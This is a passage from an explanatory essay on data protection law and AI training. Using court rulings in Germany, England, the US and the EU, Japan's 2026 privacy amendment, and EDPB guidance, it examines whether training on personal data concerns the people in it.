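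This exemption rests partly on the first reason for exempting research, that nobody is concerned, since the rule does define the research as not involving the people in the data. But it does so because the information is public or the identities are hidden, whatever the researcher's aim. Someone who wanted to study Harrow in particular, by name, could use her public posts as freely as someone collecting millions of posts to study language. Because the exemption also covers a study of one named woman, it can't show that studies using millions of people's posts are about nobody.

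Jacob Metcalf and Kate Crawford criticised this approach in *Where are human subjects in Big Data research?* (2016), while the American government was revising the Common Rule. They argued that the rule treats public datasets as low-risk because the information is already available, whereas in data science the harm often comes from combining harmless-looking datasets and drawing new conclusions from them. In one of their examples, British researchers intruded on a man's privacy by combining public information. They applied a technique from criminology to the locations of artworks by the anonymous street artist Banksy, and used the results to support identifying the man as Banksy.

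Another example was Facebook's 2014 study of emotional contagion, which changed what nearly 700,000 users saw in their news feeds and measured the mood of their posts. Cornell University decided that its researchers did not need ethical review because Facebook had run the experiment and they had worked only with the results. Metcalf and Crawford concluded that ethics rules need a better account of how data science affects people researchers never meet.

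Their examples are not quite like training, because the Banksy study aimed at one person and Facebook deliberately intervened in people's lives. But their point about combining data applies to general models, which draw on many datasets at once. Even if American ethics boards reviewed training, they would have trouble addressing this point, because under the Common Rule they should not count the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained as research risks.

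### Cases in which the data user won

Robert Kneschke, a German photographer, sued the non-profit association LAION for using one of his photographs. LAION had built a free dataset for training image models, containing 5.85 billion links to online images and a description of each image. To build it, LAION's software downloaded each image and checked whether the description matched. According to the law blog Technology's Legal Edge, the Hamburg Regional Court dismissed the claim in September 2024 under the research exception in section 60d of the German Copyright Act. The court held that creating a training dataset can be scientific research, even if companies also use the dataset.

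The Higher Regional Court of Hamburg dismissed Kneschke's appeal on 10 December 2025, relying on two copyright exceptions. It accepted the research exception because LAION is a non-profit organisation and gives its results away. It also applied section 44b, which lets anyone copy works to analyse them automatically for patterns, trends and correlations (text and data mining), unless the rightholder has opted out in machine-readable form. The picture agency's website had prohibited automated downloading in ordinary English, but Kneschke had not shown that machines could interpret such a notice in 2021.

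The court applied the word "patterns" only to the check of images against descriptions, so the judgment supports the developers' claim less than it seems to. The court left open whether training a generative model is also text and data mining, and it allowed a further appeal to the Federal Court of Justice. More importantly, this is a copyright case. If Kneschke had photographed Harrow, the ruling would mean he couldn't stop LAION from copying the picture, but it wouldn't settle whether the picture was personal data about her or whether LAION could lawfully process it.

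An English case about prescriptions is better support for developers. Source Informatics wanted to buy prescription details from pharmacists, including doctors' names but not patients', and sell the information to drug companies for marketing. The Department of Health advised that pharmacists who took part would breach patients' confidence, even though the data was anonymous. In *R v Department of Health, ex parte Source Informatics* (2000), the Court of Appeal disagreed. It reasoned that the duty of confidence protects patients' privacy and does not give them ownership of the information, so a reasonable pharmacist's conscience would not be troubled if the patients stayed anonymous.

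Here the court did accept the first reason. The patients had not consented and the purpose was commercial, but the judges thought the scheme left the patients' privacy intact. A developer could say much the same about a model that learns how people write about epilepsy. But the pharmacists would have removed the patients' identities before handing anything over, whereas a crawler copies Harrow's post with her name on it. The judges were also applying the English law of confidence, not a data protection law that treats anonymisation itself as processing.

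*Dinerstein v Google* (2023) is closer to AI development, but its result is less informative. The University of Chicago's medical centre gave Google several years of patient records for research on software that would predict patients' medical needs. It had removed names but left in dates and doctors' notes, and Google promised in the contract not to identify anyone. Matt Dinerstein, a former patient, argued that Google could recognise patients by comparing the dates with the location data it held about them. The federal appeals court for the Seventh Circuit ordered his case dismissed because he had not plausibly alleged that Google had tried to identify him or was about to. He therefore lacked standing, the right to bring the claim in federal court, which requires a concrete injury or an imminent risk of one.

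Developers can fairly cite the case to show that some judges see no injury in the mere use of de-identified records. But a ruling on standing does not decide whether the use was lawful, let alone whether it concerned the patients. The promise not to identify anyone was also a safeguard one would expect if the use concerned the patients.

### Cases in which people had a complaint

The Royal Free hospital trust in London gave DeepMind, an AI company that Google owns, identifiable records of about 1.6 million patients so it could help test Streams, an app that alerts doctors to acute kidney injury. Nobody needed to learn anything about a particular patient to test the app, but the UK's Information Commissioner found in July 2017 that the trust had broken data protection law. The trust had not told patients enough, they would not reasonably have expected this use, and it had not shown that testing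 required so many records.

This counts against the view that an impersonal aim is enough. The precedent is limited, though, because the trust had defended the transfer as part of patients' care, not under a research exemption. Streams also used a fixed formula and did not learn from the records, and the Commissioner imposed no fine. A patient, Andrew Prismall, later sued Google and DeepMind on behalf of everyone affected, but the English courts rejected the claim. He had based it on what all 1.6 million people had in common, and the judges held that this was too little to give each of them a viable claim. The regulator could therefore object to the transfer as a whole even though the courts would not assume that it had seriously affected every patient.

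Members of the Havasupai Tribe, who live in the Grand Canyon, had a different complaint, about what researchers studied with their blood. From 1990 they gave samples to Arizona State University researchers, hoping to learn why diabetes was so common among them. The consent form referred more broadly to the causes of behavioural and medical disorders. Researchers also used the samples to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and the tribe's ancient migrations. The migration research contradicted the tribe's account of its origins, and many members found the work on schizophrenia and inbreeding stigmatising.

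The university settled in 2010, paying $700,000 to 41 members of the tribe and returning the remaining samples. No court decided whether the researchers had wronged anyone, so the case set no legal precedent. But it shows a weakness in the idea that findings about a group concern none of its members. A published claim about inbreeding among the Havasupai affects a member of the tribe whether or not it names her. The same might be true of a model that learned a demeaning generalisation about people with epilepsy, though Harrow's link to millions of others with the condition is much looser than membership of a small tribe.

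In the Cambridge Analytica affair, people who said they were gathering data for research used it for targeting. In 2014 Aleksandr Kogan, a psychologist at Cambridge University, offered Facebook users a personality test through an app. About 270,000 people took it, and the app also collected data about their friends. Facebook estimated that it collected data about up to 87 million people in all. According to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), users were told that the app would not download their names or other identifying information because its developers were interested in their demographics and likes. But the app collected their Facebook IDs, which led to their profiles.

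Kogan's company then used the test results to train an algorithm that predicted personality from Facebook likes. It applied the algorithm to the friends, who had never taken the test, and Cambridge Analytica matched the scores to American voter records for use in political advertising. The algorithm itself looks like statistics, but, as with the pharmacy's voucher, Kogan's company used it to draw conclusions about particular people.

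Developers can reply that the app deceived its users and that Kogan's company intended to profile voters from the start, neither of which is true of ordinary training. The UK regulator later found that Cambridge Analytica's methods were largely standard and that some of its staff doubted their accuracy, so the effect on voters may have been small. In 2019 the FTC found that Cambridge Analytica had deceived users. It ordered the company, by then bankrupt, to delete the data and any algorithms or equations derived from it.

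## How did Japan write the claim into law in 2026?

In July 2026 the Diet, Japan's parliament, amended the Act on the Protection of Personal Information so that companies can collect and share some personal data without consent if they use it only to create statistics. The government told the Diet that this can include AI development. The exemption rests on the idea that such work produces nothing about any individual. Japan is now closer to the developers' claim than Europe or the United States is, but its law makes the claim a condition that developers have to meet.

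Japan's Cabinet approved the amendment bill on 7 April and sent it to the Diet, as Tanaka and Wachi reported in *Navigating Japan's proposed APPI amendments*. The House of Representatives passed it on 26 May and the House of Councillors on 10 July, so the trade blogs that say Japan enacted it in April are wrong. Japan promulgated it on 17 July as Act No. 56 of 2026. Some criminal penalties take effect in January 2027, and the main part, including the exemption, must take effect by July 2028.

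### Why developers wanted an exemption

Japanese law generally lets a company collect and use personal data without consent if it states its purpose. But according to the law firm A&O Shearman's *Amendments to the Act on the Protection of Personal Information promulgated* (2026), a company needs consent to acquire sensitive data or to give personal data to someone else, and it cannot rely on legitimate interests for such sharing as it might under the GDPR. Sensitive data includes a person's medical history, beliefs and criminal record. With limited exceptions, the consent rule applies even if the information is already online.

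If a neighbour mentions Ines Harrow's epilepsy in a blog post about a charity run, a developer that copies the post acquires sensitive data about her and may need her consent. Kurita, a legal scholar at Nagoya University, points out in *AI・機械学習と個人の権利* that a developer would have to work out which pages contain such data, find the people concerned and ask them, which could make training prohibitively expensive.

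The Personal Information Protection Commission (PPC), Japan's privacy regulator, had already applied the consent rule to ChatGPT. In June 2023 it sent OpenAI a notice telling the company not to acquire sensitive data without consent. Watanabe, Koshida, Iwata and colleagues (2026), of the Miyake law firm, in *個人情報保護法等改正法案と生成 AI*, list what the PPC asked OpenAI to do when gathering training data:

- try to keep sensitive data out of what it collects;
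- reduce any that gets in, as soon as possible after collection;
- if some still turns up, delete it or make the person unidentifiable before turning the material into a training dataset;
- stop collecting sensitive data from particular sites if the person or the PPC asks, unless it has a good reason to refuse.

These four demands apply whether or not OpenAI was looking for anyone. The notice also left developers unsure whether they could lawfully crawl the web at scale, since no filter catches every diagnosis. The amendment would remove much of that uncertainty, although the Miyake lawyers expect the demands to remain a practical guide.

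### A definition in five steps

Article 2(13) of the amended law defines a new term, "creation of statistics, etc.". Watanabe (2026), in *令和８年改正個人情報保護法の公布のご報告*, a newsletter on the finished law, breaks the definition into five requirements, all of which an activity has to meet:

1. It starts from a large quantity of information. Analysing the purchases of 100,000 people qualifies, but judging one person's creditworthiness does not.
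2. It extracts information about the elements of that large quantity and classifies, compares or otherwise analyses it.
3. It produces information about the tendencies or properties of the whole.
4. What it produces is not information about individuals.
5. The PPC's rules designate it as an activity unlikely to harm individuals' rights and interests.

Training a general model plausibly meets the first three requirements, for much the same reasons that it resembles statistics. It is harder to show that the result is not information about individuals, because a model may also contain information about particular people.

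Recital 162 of the GDPR has a similar condition on results, but it also rules out using the result to support decisions about particular people. Article 2(13) does not expressly rule out such use. Japan's limits on use are in other articles and mainly apply to the data rather than the result.

The Personal Information Protection Commission had been careful not to promise that all AI development would qualify. According to a note in its policy paper of 9 January, *個人情報保護法 いわゆる３年ごと見直しの制度改正方針* (2026), the exemption would include "AI development, etc. that can be classed as creation of statistics, etc." The Miyake lawyers therefore look at each stage of development separately. They think the first, largest stage of training probably qualifies, and that later training to add general knowledge of a field may qualify too. Adapting a model to one person's tastes or past behaviour may not. A company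 that puts someone's data into a prompt to get an answer about them cannot rely on the exemption simply because it is using AI.

### What companies may do without consent

The exemption has three parts, with somewhat different conditions:

| | Article 30-2(1) | Article 30-2(5) | Article 31-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What may a company do without consent? | Acquire sensitive data | Give personal data to another organisation | Give another organisation information such as browsing histories that is not yet personal data |
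| Must the information be public? | Yes, at the time of acquisition | No | No |
| Who must publish their name and plans? | The company acquiring it | Both sides | Both sides |
| Do they need a written agreement? | No | Yes | Yes |

So a developer could copy the blog post about Harrow under Article 30-2(1), but not her hospital file. The hospital could still give the developer her file under Article 30-2(5), because that provision is not limited to public information.

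The recipient's only purpose must be to create statistics. It must keep its public notice up to date for as long as it handles the data, and it may not use the data for anything beyond what it announced. It also cannot use the exemption to pass the data on to another company. These rules also apply to copies and processed versions of the data, as long as they are still information about a living individual. If a finished model is not information about individuals, these restrictions apparently don't apply when its developer sells it.

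A company cannot avoid the conditions by acting as a contractor. Under the new Article 30-3, a contractor may handle a client's data only as far as the job requires, and Watanabe cites training a general model on that data as an example of a breach. If a hospital hired an AI company to build a diagnostic tool, the company could not add the patient records to its general training data without another legal basis.

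Companies that break the rules of the exemption may have to pay a surcharge, the first financial penalty the PPC can impose directly. The PPC can order one only if the company gained money or other consideration from the violation, failed to take reasonable care, seriously harmed people's rights and affected more than 1,000 people. The surcharge roughly equals what the company gained. If the PPC caught only half of all violations, breaking the rules would still be profitable on average, leaving aside other penalties and the higher surcharges for repeat offenders. Opposition members complained that the amounts were too low and the scope too narrow. The government called the scheme a "small start" and promised to revisit it in the law's three-yearly reviews.

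### Medical records with names attached

On 12 May 2026, members of the House of Representatives asked whether hospitals could hand over unpublished medical histories, with names and addresses, without asking the patients. The government confirmed that they could, if the recipient used the records only to create statistics. The recipient could be a company, a sole trader or a public body. In his report on the debate, *令和８年改正個人情報保護法案 国会審議状況のご報告* (2026), Watanabe describes this as the most contested part of the bill.

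Critics wanted hospitals to remove names and addresses before handing over data. The responsible minister replied that this was easy in structured records, but that much medical information is free text and a blanket duty would overburden hospitals. However, the exemption covers only data the recipient needs for its purpose. A hospital breaks the law if it hands over a name that is clearly unnecessary and easy to remove. The minister, a former emergency doctor, gave the example of images that track pancreatic cancer, which are just as useful without the patient's name.

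This is close to the reasoning in *Huber*, where the European Court of Justice held that a statistical aim did not justify keeping named records. The Japanese government accepted the principle but gave more weight to the cost of removing names. For a developer, the cost may matter more than the principle, because training data for general models is mostly free text.

Critics also pointed out that Japan already has a medical data law that lets only certified operators handle patient records for reuse. They found it odd that an ordinary company could now get the same kind of data under the general law without certification. The government answered that requiring certification would create a barrier to entry and defeat the purpose of the exemption. The health ministry added that following the exemption's rules does not automatically free a doctor from the duty of confidentiality, although it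 counts in the doctor's favour.

Three opposition groups in the House of Councillors proposed removing sensitive data from the exemption altogether. A committee voted the proposal down on 8 July, two days before the bill passed.

### Does training anonymise the data?

Expert witnesses questioned the exemption more fundamentally. They told the Diet that training a foundation model (roughly, a general model) is not a way of anonymising data. If the training data is personal, someone might still reconstruct it from the model, or use membership inference to work out whose records the model was trained on.

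The government replied that the exemption requires companies to process personal data until the result is no longer information about individuals. It argued that such a result is even more general than anonymised data, so the risk of identifying anyone is extremely low. It also promised rules against reconstruction and said that scoring individuals or targeting them with advertising falls outside the definition.

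This reply does not really answer the objection. The witnesses doubted that training brings data into the state the law requires, and the government replied by restating the requirement. If a model has memorised Harrow's diagnosis, the diagnosis is still in the model regardless of the legal definition.

The government also accepted that no general technique can prove that a model has completely erased personal information it learned. Even so, it decided not to require advance review or outside audits, and planned to rely on guidelines and later investigations. It said a company that had taken necessary and reasonable measures would not automatically be breaking the rules, or owe a surcharge, if some link to individuals remained.

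There is a sensible case for this leniency. Nobody can check a model for every record in its training data, and a law that punished companies for one diagnosis left in a model would deter careful developers as well as careless ones. But the leniency makes the claim about the product much weaker, because a developer might only have to make reasonable efforts to produce a model that holds no information about particular people, rather than actually produce one.

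The committees of both houses attached resolutions of 14 points each, which Watanabe (2026) reproduces in *令和８年改正個人情報保護法の成立のご報告*. Such resolutions do not bind the PPC but are likely to influence its rules. Both resolutions call for measures to stop anyone from identifying people by matching the results with other information. The House of Representatives committee also warned against interpreting "creation of statistics, etc." so narrowly that the exemption shrinks in practice.

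The House of Councillors committee left that warning out. It asked for the term to be interpreted properly, in view of the GDPR and other foreign laws, and for the PPC to take full account of the risk that AI models will identify particular people or infer sensitive data about them. Including inference goes further than the witnesses' point about reconstruction, because it also covers cases like the employer who pastes Harrow's emails into a model that has retained nothing about her.

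### Data protection as protection from decisions

Hiromitsu Takagi, a researcher at Japan's National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology, developed a theory that supports such an exemption. He presented it to a government panel in January 2025, and his remarks are in the minutes of the Digital Administrative and Fiscal Reform Council's *第２回データ利活用制度・システム検討会* (2025). He argues that the main purpose of data protection law is to protect people from inappropriate decisions based on their data, not to protect personal data for its own sake.

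Takagi bases this partly on the history of the privacy guidelines adopted in 1980 by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Japan's law follows those guidelines. Jon Bing, a Norwegian professor and key figure in the work on them, described data protection as protecting the interests people have when their data is used in decisions that may affect them. Takagi also traces the idea to an American government report of 1973.

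For example, a lender might infer a customer's taste in music from her listening history, find that fans of one genre repay their loans less often, and lower her credit limit. Takagi considers this decision unfair even if the correlation is real, because musical taste has no rational connection with creditworthiness. He sees limits on reusing and sharing data as precautions against such decisions, since reused or shared data is more likely to be used where it is irrelevant. In his theory, confidentiality and freedom from unwanted sales calls are secondary interests that these limits partly protect as a side effect.

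The law can therefore relax the precautions if it guarantees that nobody will use the data to make decisions about the people in it. Takagi gives statistics as an example. He also argues that people have no separate right to stop their data being used for a new purpose, because recognizing one would mean mistaking the precaution for the goal.

The head of the PPC's secretariat similarly suggested at the same meeting that the law may not always need to give people a say when the handling of their data does not directly affect them. He mentioned generative AI as a case where this might matter. A year later, the PPC proposed in its policy paper to rethink people's involvement based on whether the handling affects their rights and interests.

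Ryoji Mori, a lawyer, took the opposite view in the PPC's consultations. According to Takagi, Mori accepts that a company may turn data it already holds into statistics. But he regards collecting new data for that purpose, or giving the data to someone else first, as an additional act that requires the person's involvement. He considers that involvement essential to handling data properly.

Takagi objects that Mori gives no reason for treating the additional act differently. One possible reason is that every transfer creates another copy, which someone may leak or misuse before anyone has produced statistics. The amendment tries to deal with this through security duties and the ban on passing data along, but Harrow may still reasonably care whether her hospital file stays at the hospital.

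Consumer groups told the PPC that, apart from leaks, the harm is that people cannot choose whether a company uses their data. MyDataJapan, an association of technologists, also wanted individuals to decide. Takagi replied that only experts can judge the risks, so leaving the choice to consumers favours the strong. He is probably right that few people can assess a data-sharing scheme from a consent form. But people can object for reasons other than risk. Many Havasupai members objected to research into their origins, although the researchers were not using it to make decisions about them.

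Takagi also wanted more than the Diet enacted. He called for a legal requirement that data be relevant to any decision based on it, a right for people to stop irrelevant uses, and direct intervention by the PPC. The amendment bars companies from using the exempted data to score people, which fits his theory. But the government mostly relied on existing bans on improper use and discrimination to cover decisions that someone later makes with the help of a model. In their resolutions, both committees only asked the government to keep studying rules on profiling.

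In *CNIL's Misunderstanding of "Statistical Purposes" under the GDPR* (2026), Takagi argues for the same approach in Europe and criticises guidance from France's privacy regulator, the CNIL. The CNIL held in 2024 that using statistical techniques to train a model is not enough to make the purpose statistical, because developers do not want aggregate data for its own sake. This objection is weaker under Article 2(13), which defines the activity mainly by what it produces rather than why anyone wants the result.

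### A model that can recite a record

Suppose many websites copy the neighbour's blog post, and a finished model outputs the sentence about Harrow's epilepsy when someone types her name. The PPC still has to settle, in its rules and guidelines, whether the developer was creating statistics. Watanabe's open questions include when AI development qualifies, how to tell whether the link to individuals is gone, and what measures against reconstruction are adequate.

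On a strict reading, the model does not meet the definition, because a sentence about Harrow's epilepsy is information about an individual. The PPC's power to designate low-risk activities does not obviously help, since it adds to the requirement about results rather than replacing it. But general models can state facts about public figures, so hardly any would qualify on this reading, although the government clearly meant the exemption to cover some.

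The government's answer about reasonable measures suggests a more lenient reading. A developer might qualify if it removed duplicates, masked names, used differential privacy to limit the influence of single records, or filtered the model's answers. But a filter can stop a chat assistant from repeating Harrow's diagnosis and still leave it in the weights, where someone with a copy of the model might recover it. The Miyake lawyers warn that giving a trained model to another company might therefore count as passing on the original data, depending on how much of that data the model retains and whether anyone can restore it.

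The PPC could also treat public figures and private people differently, or require developers to test for recitation before release. Testing would help because a developer has to rely on the exemption when it collects the data, but can only find out after training what the model has retained.

Before the bill reached the Diet, another panel had discussed this risk while considering how to pseudonymise patient records under the separate law on medical data. The Cabinet Office's *第１回次世代医療基盤法に基づく医療情報の仮名加工に関する会議 議事要旨* (2026) records one opinion that a generative model trained on the text of such records might output sensitive details, but that the proposed method was acceptable if someone reviewed each release of data first. The new exemption has no such review. Unless the PPC requires testing, a company could rely on the exemption without finding out whether its model can output Harrow's diagnosis.

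## Do European courts and regulators accept that training targets nobody?

Japan's exemption depends mainly on what a developer produces, while the EU debate has focused more on what the developer is looking for. In May 2025 a German court accepted that Meta's training was not directed at particular people, which helped Meta on two points of law. The court still applied data protection law to the training, and European regulators have since proposed stricter duties than the court imposed.

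### Meta's plan before the Cologne court

On 14 April 2025 Meta announced that it would train its AI on what adults in Europe had posted publicly on Facebook and Instagram, including comments, photos and profile pictures. Verbraucherzentrale NRW, a consumer association in the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia, asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne to stop the training. The court heard the case on 22 May and refused the next day, four days before Meta planned to start. The association has published the judgment (case 15 UKl 2/25).

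This was an interim ruling. The judges reviewed the law only summarily, Meta only had to show that its factual claims were more likely true than not, and the court could not refer questions to the Court of Justice of the EU. According to *Meta Platforms (ex Facebook) Aktie*, a German news report, neither side could appeal, though the association said it would consider a full trial.

The court found that Meta would be processing personal data, and Meta did not dispute this. Meta planned to filter out details such as names, phone numbers and account numbers, but both sides accepted that this would not make the posts fully anonymous. Meta therefore needed a legal ground, and it relied on legitimate interests.

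### How the court weighed the interests

The court tested three conditions in turn: a legitimate interest, a need for the data, and a balance between that interest and people's rights.

The first condition was easy to meet, because a commercial interest can be legitimate. Meta described an assistant, adapted to regional customs, that would answer questions in chats and help people plan a holiday.

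On the second, the association suggested that Meta could use anonymised or artificial data, or only people's conversations with its AI. It also argued that every single item of data had to be necessary. The court saw no reliable alternative and refused to set requirements that nobody could meet. In a conference talk summarising the judgment, Moos (2025) notes that the court did not question the need for each data point.

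The third condition was much closer. The court found that training would considerably impair users' interests and fundamental rights. A model might memorise personal data, and Meta could delete such data from a trained model only to a limited extent. Users could reasonably expect Meta to train only on what they posted from 26 June 2024, when it had first planned to start. The court did not accept that AI companies' practice of scraping the web had created an earlier expectation, since the practice might be abusive.

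Still, Meta won, partly because the posts were already public and searchable, and users had about six weeks to object or make them private. The court also gave Meta's interest extra weight because EU lawmakers had said in the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, that they wanted Europe to lead in trustworthy AI.

Two parts of this reasoning look weak. The first is how the court treated people who appear in someone else's posts. Suppose Ines Harrow's neighbour had written about Harrow's epilepsy on a public Facebook page. Only the neighbour could have kept the post out of the training data, and if a school or club had posted it, nobody could have objected. The court admitted that people in Harrow's position could not protect themselves, but considered the effect on them rather slight.

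The second is that the court looked only at training and its direct consequences. It left out disinformation, manipulation and other harm from later use, because such harm was not yet foreseeable enough and people could sue over it separately. In *AI hot mess*, a critical essay, the German law professor Pesch (2025) objects that the judgment never mentions Llama, the general model Meta was training, or what people use it for. She argues that the court could not assess the risks without considering these. An interim court has good reason not to speculate about every possible use, but it is hard to say how much a person has at stake in training without considering anything the model might later do.

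### A ban that waits for a request

The GDPR bans processing data that reveals someone's health, religion or political opinions, among other things, unless a listed exception applies, and legitimate interests is not one of them. The Cologne court was certain that Meta's dataset would contain such data. It applied one exception, for information that a person has manifestly made public, to what users had posted about themselves. No exception covered what they had posted about others, such as the neighbour's remark about Harrow.

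The claim that training targets nobody could have decided the case, but the case law was against it. The Court of Justice of the EU had held twice that the ban on processing sensitive data applies whether or not a company is trying to obtain such data. In a 2023 case also involving Meta, it added that if a company collects sensitive and other data together and cannot separate them at the time of collection, one sensitive item brings the whole dataset under the ban. The Cologne judges quoted this passage, so they knew about the problem.

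They found a way around it in *GC and Others* (2019), a Court of Justice case about search engines, which copy sensitive pages along with everything else. The Court held that the ban applies to search engines, but only within their "responsibilities, powers and capabilities". In practice, a search engine has to check whether a link breaks the ban when the person concerned asks. The Cologne court reasoned similarly that if a developer isn't targeting sensitive data in training, someone like Harrow has to "activate" the ban by asking the company to remove her data.

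A briefing by the law firm Freshfields, *Higher Regional Court of Cologne backs Meta's AI training* (2025), instead traces this reasoning to *Google Spain* (2014), in which the Court of Justice first held that people can ask a search engine to remove links from the results for their name. *GC and Others* builds on that case. But *Google Spain* also counts against developers, because the Court held that a search engine processes personal data even though its software treats that data the same as any other information. Google meant something very similar when it called training "agnostic".

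The Cologne court also argued that a literal reading of the ban would make it impossible to train general models on mass data in the EU, because any very large dataset will contain some sensitive data. In the AI Act, lawmakers acknowledged that generative models need vast amounts of data but added no exception for untargeted sensitive data. The court inferred that they had not thought one was necessary. Freshfields finds this reasoning compelling and warns that a ban would significantly weaken Europe as a technology hub.

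The inference is doubtful. Lawmakers may equally have added no exception because they wanted the ban to stay, and the court itself noted earlier in the judgment that the AI Act generally leaves the GDPR untouched. The comparison with search engines is also imperfect. When a search engine removes a link, people who search for Harrow's name no longer find the page through it. If she asks Meta to remove the post after training, the model may already have learned from it. To make that request, she would also have to know that her neighbour had written about her and that Meta had used the post.

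Pesch finds this part of the judgment the most irritating, since the GDPR does not allow legitimate interests to justify processing sensitive data. The judges were not entirely sure either. Heise online's *Cologne ruling* reports that they indicated they would refer the question to the Court of Justice if the case went to a full trial.

Even if they were right, the ruling would not establish that the neighbour's post doesn't concern Harrow. The court let her in particular trigger the ban, which only makes sense if the post is about her. Meta's purpose in using the post affected when Meta had to act, but the post still described her health.

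### Two platforms and one dataset

The claim that training targets nobody helped Meta more clearly under the Digital Markets Act, an EU law that restricts the largest online platforms. The Act forbids these platforms to combine personal data from one of their main services with data from another without the user's consent. Meta planned to put posts from Facebook and Instagram into the same training set.

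The court held that this was not "combining" in the legal sense, because Meta would not deliberately link data about the same person. Harrow's Facebook comments and Instagram photos might both be in the set, but as separate fragments with some identifying details removed. The rule on combining grew out of a German competition case about profiles Facebook had built by merging data about its users. It also allows combining when "the end user" consents, which suggests that lawmakers were thinking of one person's data.

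The judges acknowledged the counterargument that the rule is also meant to stop big platforms from exploiting the advantage of having several large stores of data, which Meta gains whether or not it links the posts by person. Pesch considers this argument decisive. She adds that the Commission decision the court cited in support was about personalised advertising, so one would not expect it to address training.

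Still, this seems to be the judgment's most defensible use of the claim about aim. Whether a company builds profiles matters a great deal if the rule is mainly about profiles, but if it is mainly about competition, as Pesch argues, the company's lack of interest in individuals is irrelevant. Either way, the ruling is about the word "combining", and the court had no doubt that what Meta put together was personal data.

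### How much weight the ruling can bear

Pesch interviewed two people who attended the hearing, one of them on the association's side. They told her that the judges had said Meta's plan would clearly break the Digital Markets Act, and then decided the opposite the next day. The reversal suggests that the judges found the question difficult, though they were entitled to change their minds and had very little time for such a complex interim case.

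According to the same witnesses, Hamburg's privacy regulator announced at the hearing that he would start urgent proceedings against Meta. He dropped the plan after the judgment for the sake of a consistent European position. Ireland's regulator, which leads EU oversight of Meta, had not banned the training but had asked Meta to report in October 2025 on how well its safeguards worked. A second German court, in Schleswig-Holstein, dismissed a similar application in August 2025 because it saw no urgency, without deciding whether the training was lawful.

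Other companies cannot assume they would get the same result as Meta. The law firm Taylor Wessing warns its clients that the judgment is no "free pass", because Meta had notified its users, offered them a way to object and removed direct identifiers. A developer that crawls Harrow's epilepsy forum usually has no way to notify her. The Cologne court remarked that web scraping would intrude much more on people's rights, because Meta's safeguards would not work there.

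### What regulators expect of developers

The Cologne court relied heavily on an opinion that the EDPB had adopted five months earlier at the Irish regulator's request. In the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), the regulators accept that developers may train models on the basis of legitimate interests, and give a chat assistant as an example of an interest that may qualify. (The opinion also discusses when a trained model is anonymous, which is a separate question.)

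The regulators list an interest in keeping control over one's own data, and warn that mass collection may make people feel watched and censor themselves. Harrow might stop writing about her seizures because she knows that crawlers will copy what she writes, even if nobody is looking for her.

The EDPB gives people's reasonable expectations a key role in the balance. Relevant facts include:

- whether the information was public, and whether the person made it public herself;
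- what kind of site it came from, and which privacy settings the site offered;
- whether the person has any relationship with the developer;
- whether she knows that the information is online at all.

A sentence in a privacy policy is not enough to create an expectation. This is sensible, because Harrow has no reason to read the policy of a company she has never dealt with.

As in *Huber*, having an impersonal aim also counts against the developer. A company that can reach its goal without personal data does not need that data, so it fails the second condition. The EDPB suggests replacing real names and email addresses with fake ones, and says this is particularly suitable when the substance of the data does not matter, as in training language models.

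The EDPB went further in its draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI*, adopted on 7 July 2026 and open for comment until 30 October. It distinguishes targeted scraping, which follows set criteria such as a language or topic, from untargeted scraping, in which a crawler follows whatever links it finds. The EDPB thinks untargeted scraping increases the risk, because the company knows less about whose data it has. On the developers' view, it should be less of a concern because it singles nobody out. The EDPB also warns that mass collection can give a company very detailed information about people "irrespective of whether it is intentional or not".

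Training remains possible under the draft. In one example, a developer builds a text model only from freely accessible pages that people have manifestly made public. It also limits memorisation, restricts harmful outputs, names its sources and helps people exercise their rights. The EDPB considers that this developer would generally pass the balancing test. A company that collects public voice recordings to build a voice generator and takes no precautions would fail it.

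Whether people can expect scraping depends partly on the site. The EDPB thinks users can expect it if a platform tells them that others may scrape their posts for AI and does nothing to prevent it, but not if the platform blocks crawlers and forbids AI training. By this test, the terms of Harrow's forum might matter more than the developer's intentions.

The developer's aim does reduce some of its duties. A company that doesn't need to identify people for its purpose doesn't have to collect extra information just to answer their requests. It may refuse requests for access or erasure unless the person supplies enough information to be identified. So if a developer's purpose doesn't require it to know who Harrow is, she may have to show it which post is hers.

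### The duty to act first

The EDPB also considered *GC and Others*, the precedent the Cologne court used for sensitive data. It accepted that the case can be relevant to training, but not as a general exemption. A developer has to show that its scraping resembles the work of a search engine in relevant ways, that it collects sensitive data only incidentally, and that it can't easily tell how much of it there is. The developer must also do what it can to prevent the data from spreading.

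To meet the last condition, the developer has to filter out sensitive data before collection and exclude certain kinds of sites that by their nature contain it. After collection, it has to delete any sensitive data it finds, without waiting for a request. It then has to make the model resistant to data extraction, filter the outputs and keep monitoring them.

Under the Cologne ruling, the ban on the neighbour's remark would not have applied until Harrow asked, whereas the EDPB's draft requires the developer to look for such remarks from the start. The EDPB's approach seems fairer, since only the developer knows what it has collected, even if it may not know exactly. It also fits the words "powers and capabilities" better, because a company that trains a general model can do much more than respond to requests.

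Privacy World's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026), a law blog post, fairly objects that the EDPB admits developers may not know what they have collected and cannot easily make a model unlearn it, but does not always adjust the draft's requirements to match. A developer that can't find every diagnosis in a trillion tokens can't delete them all. Much will depend on whether regulators require reasonable effort or results, which is also the open question in Japan.

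### Italy's fine on OpenAI

In December 2024, the Italian regulator announced a €15 million fine against OpenAI, partly because the company had trained ChatGPT on personal data without first identifying a suitable legal basis. It also objected that OpenAI had not given people enough information, reported a data breach or checked users' ages. It ordered the company to run a six-month public information campaign. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and challenged it in court. A court in Rome reportedly annulled the fine in March 2026.

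The fine is therefore weak evidence of what the law requires. The decision was in any case mostly about whether OpenAI had chosen a legal ground before it started, not whether legitimate interests could justify the training. But the regulator clearly assumed that OpenAI needed a ground, even though OpenAI says it was not trying to learn about private people. The Italian regulator left any continuing violations to its Irish counterpart because OpenAI had since set up its European base in Ireland.

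### Articles 88c and 88bis

In November 2025, the European Commission tried to settle which legal ground applies through its proposed Digital Omnibus. A new Article 88c of the GDPR would have confirmed that companies may rely on legitimate interests to develop and run AI, unless another law requires consent or people's interests outweigh the company's. Companies would have had to limit the data they used, guard against disclosing data a model retained, and give people an unconditional right to object. A separate exception would have covered sensitive data that remained in a dataset or model despite a company's efforts to avoid it.

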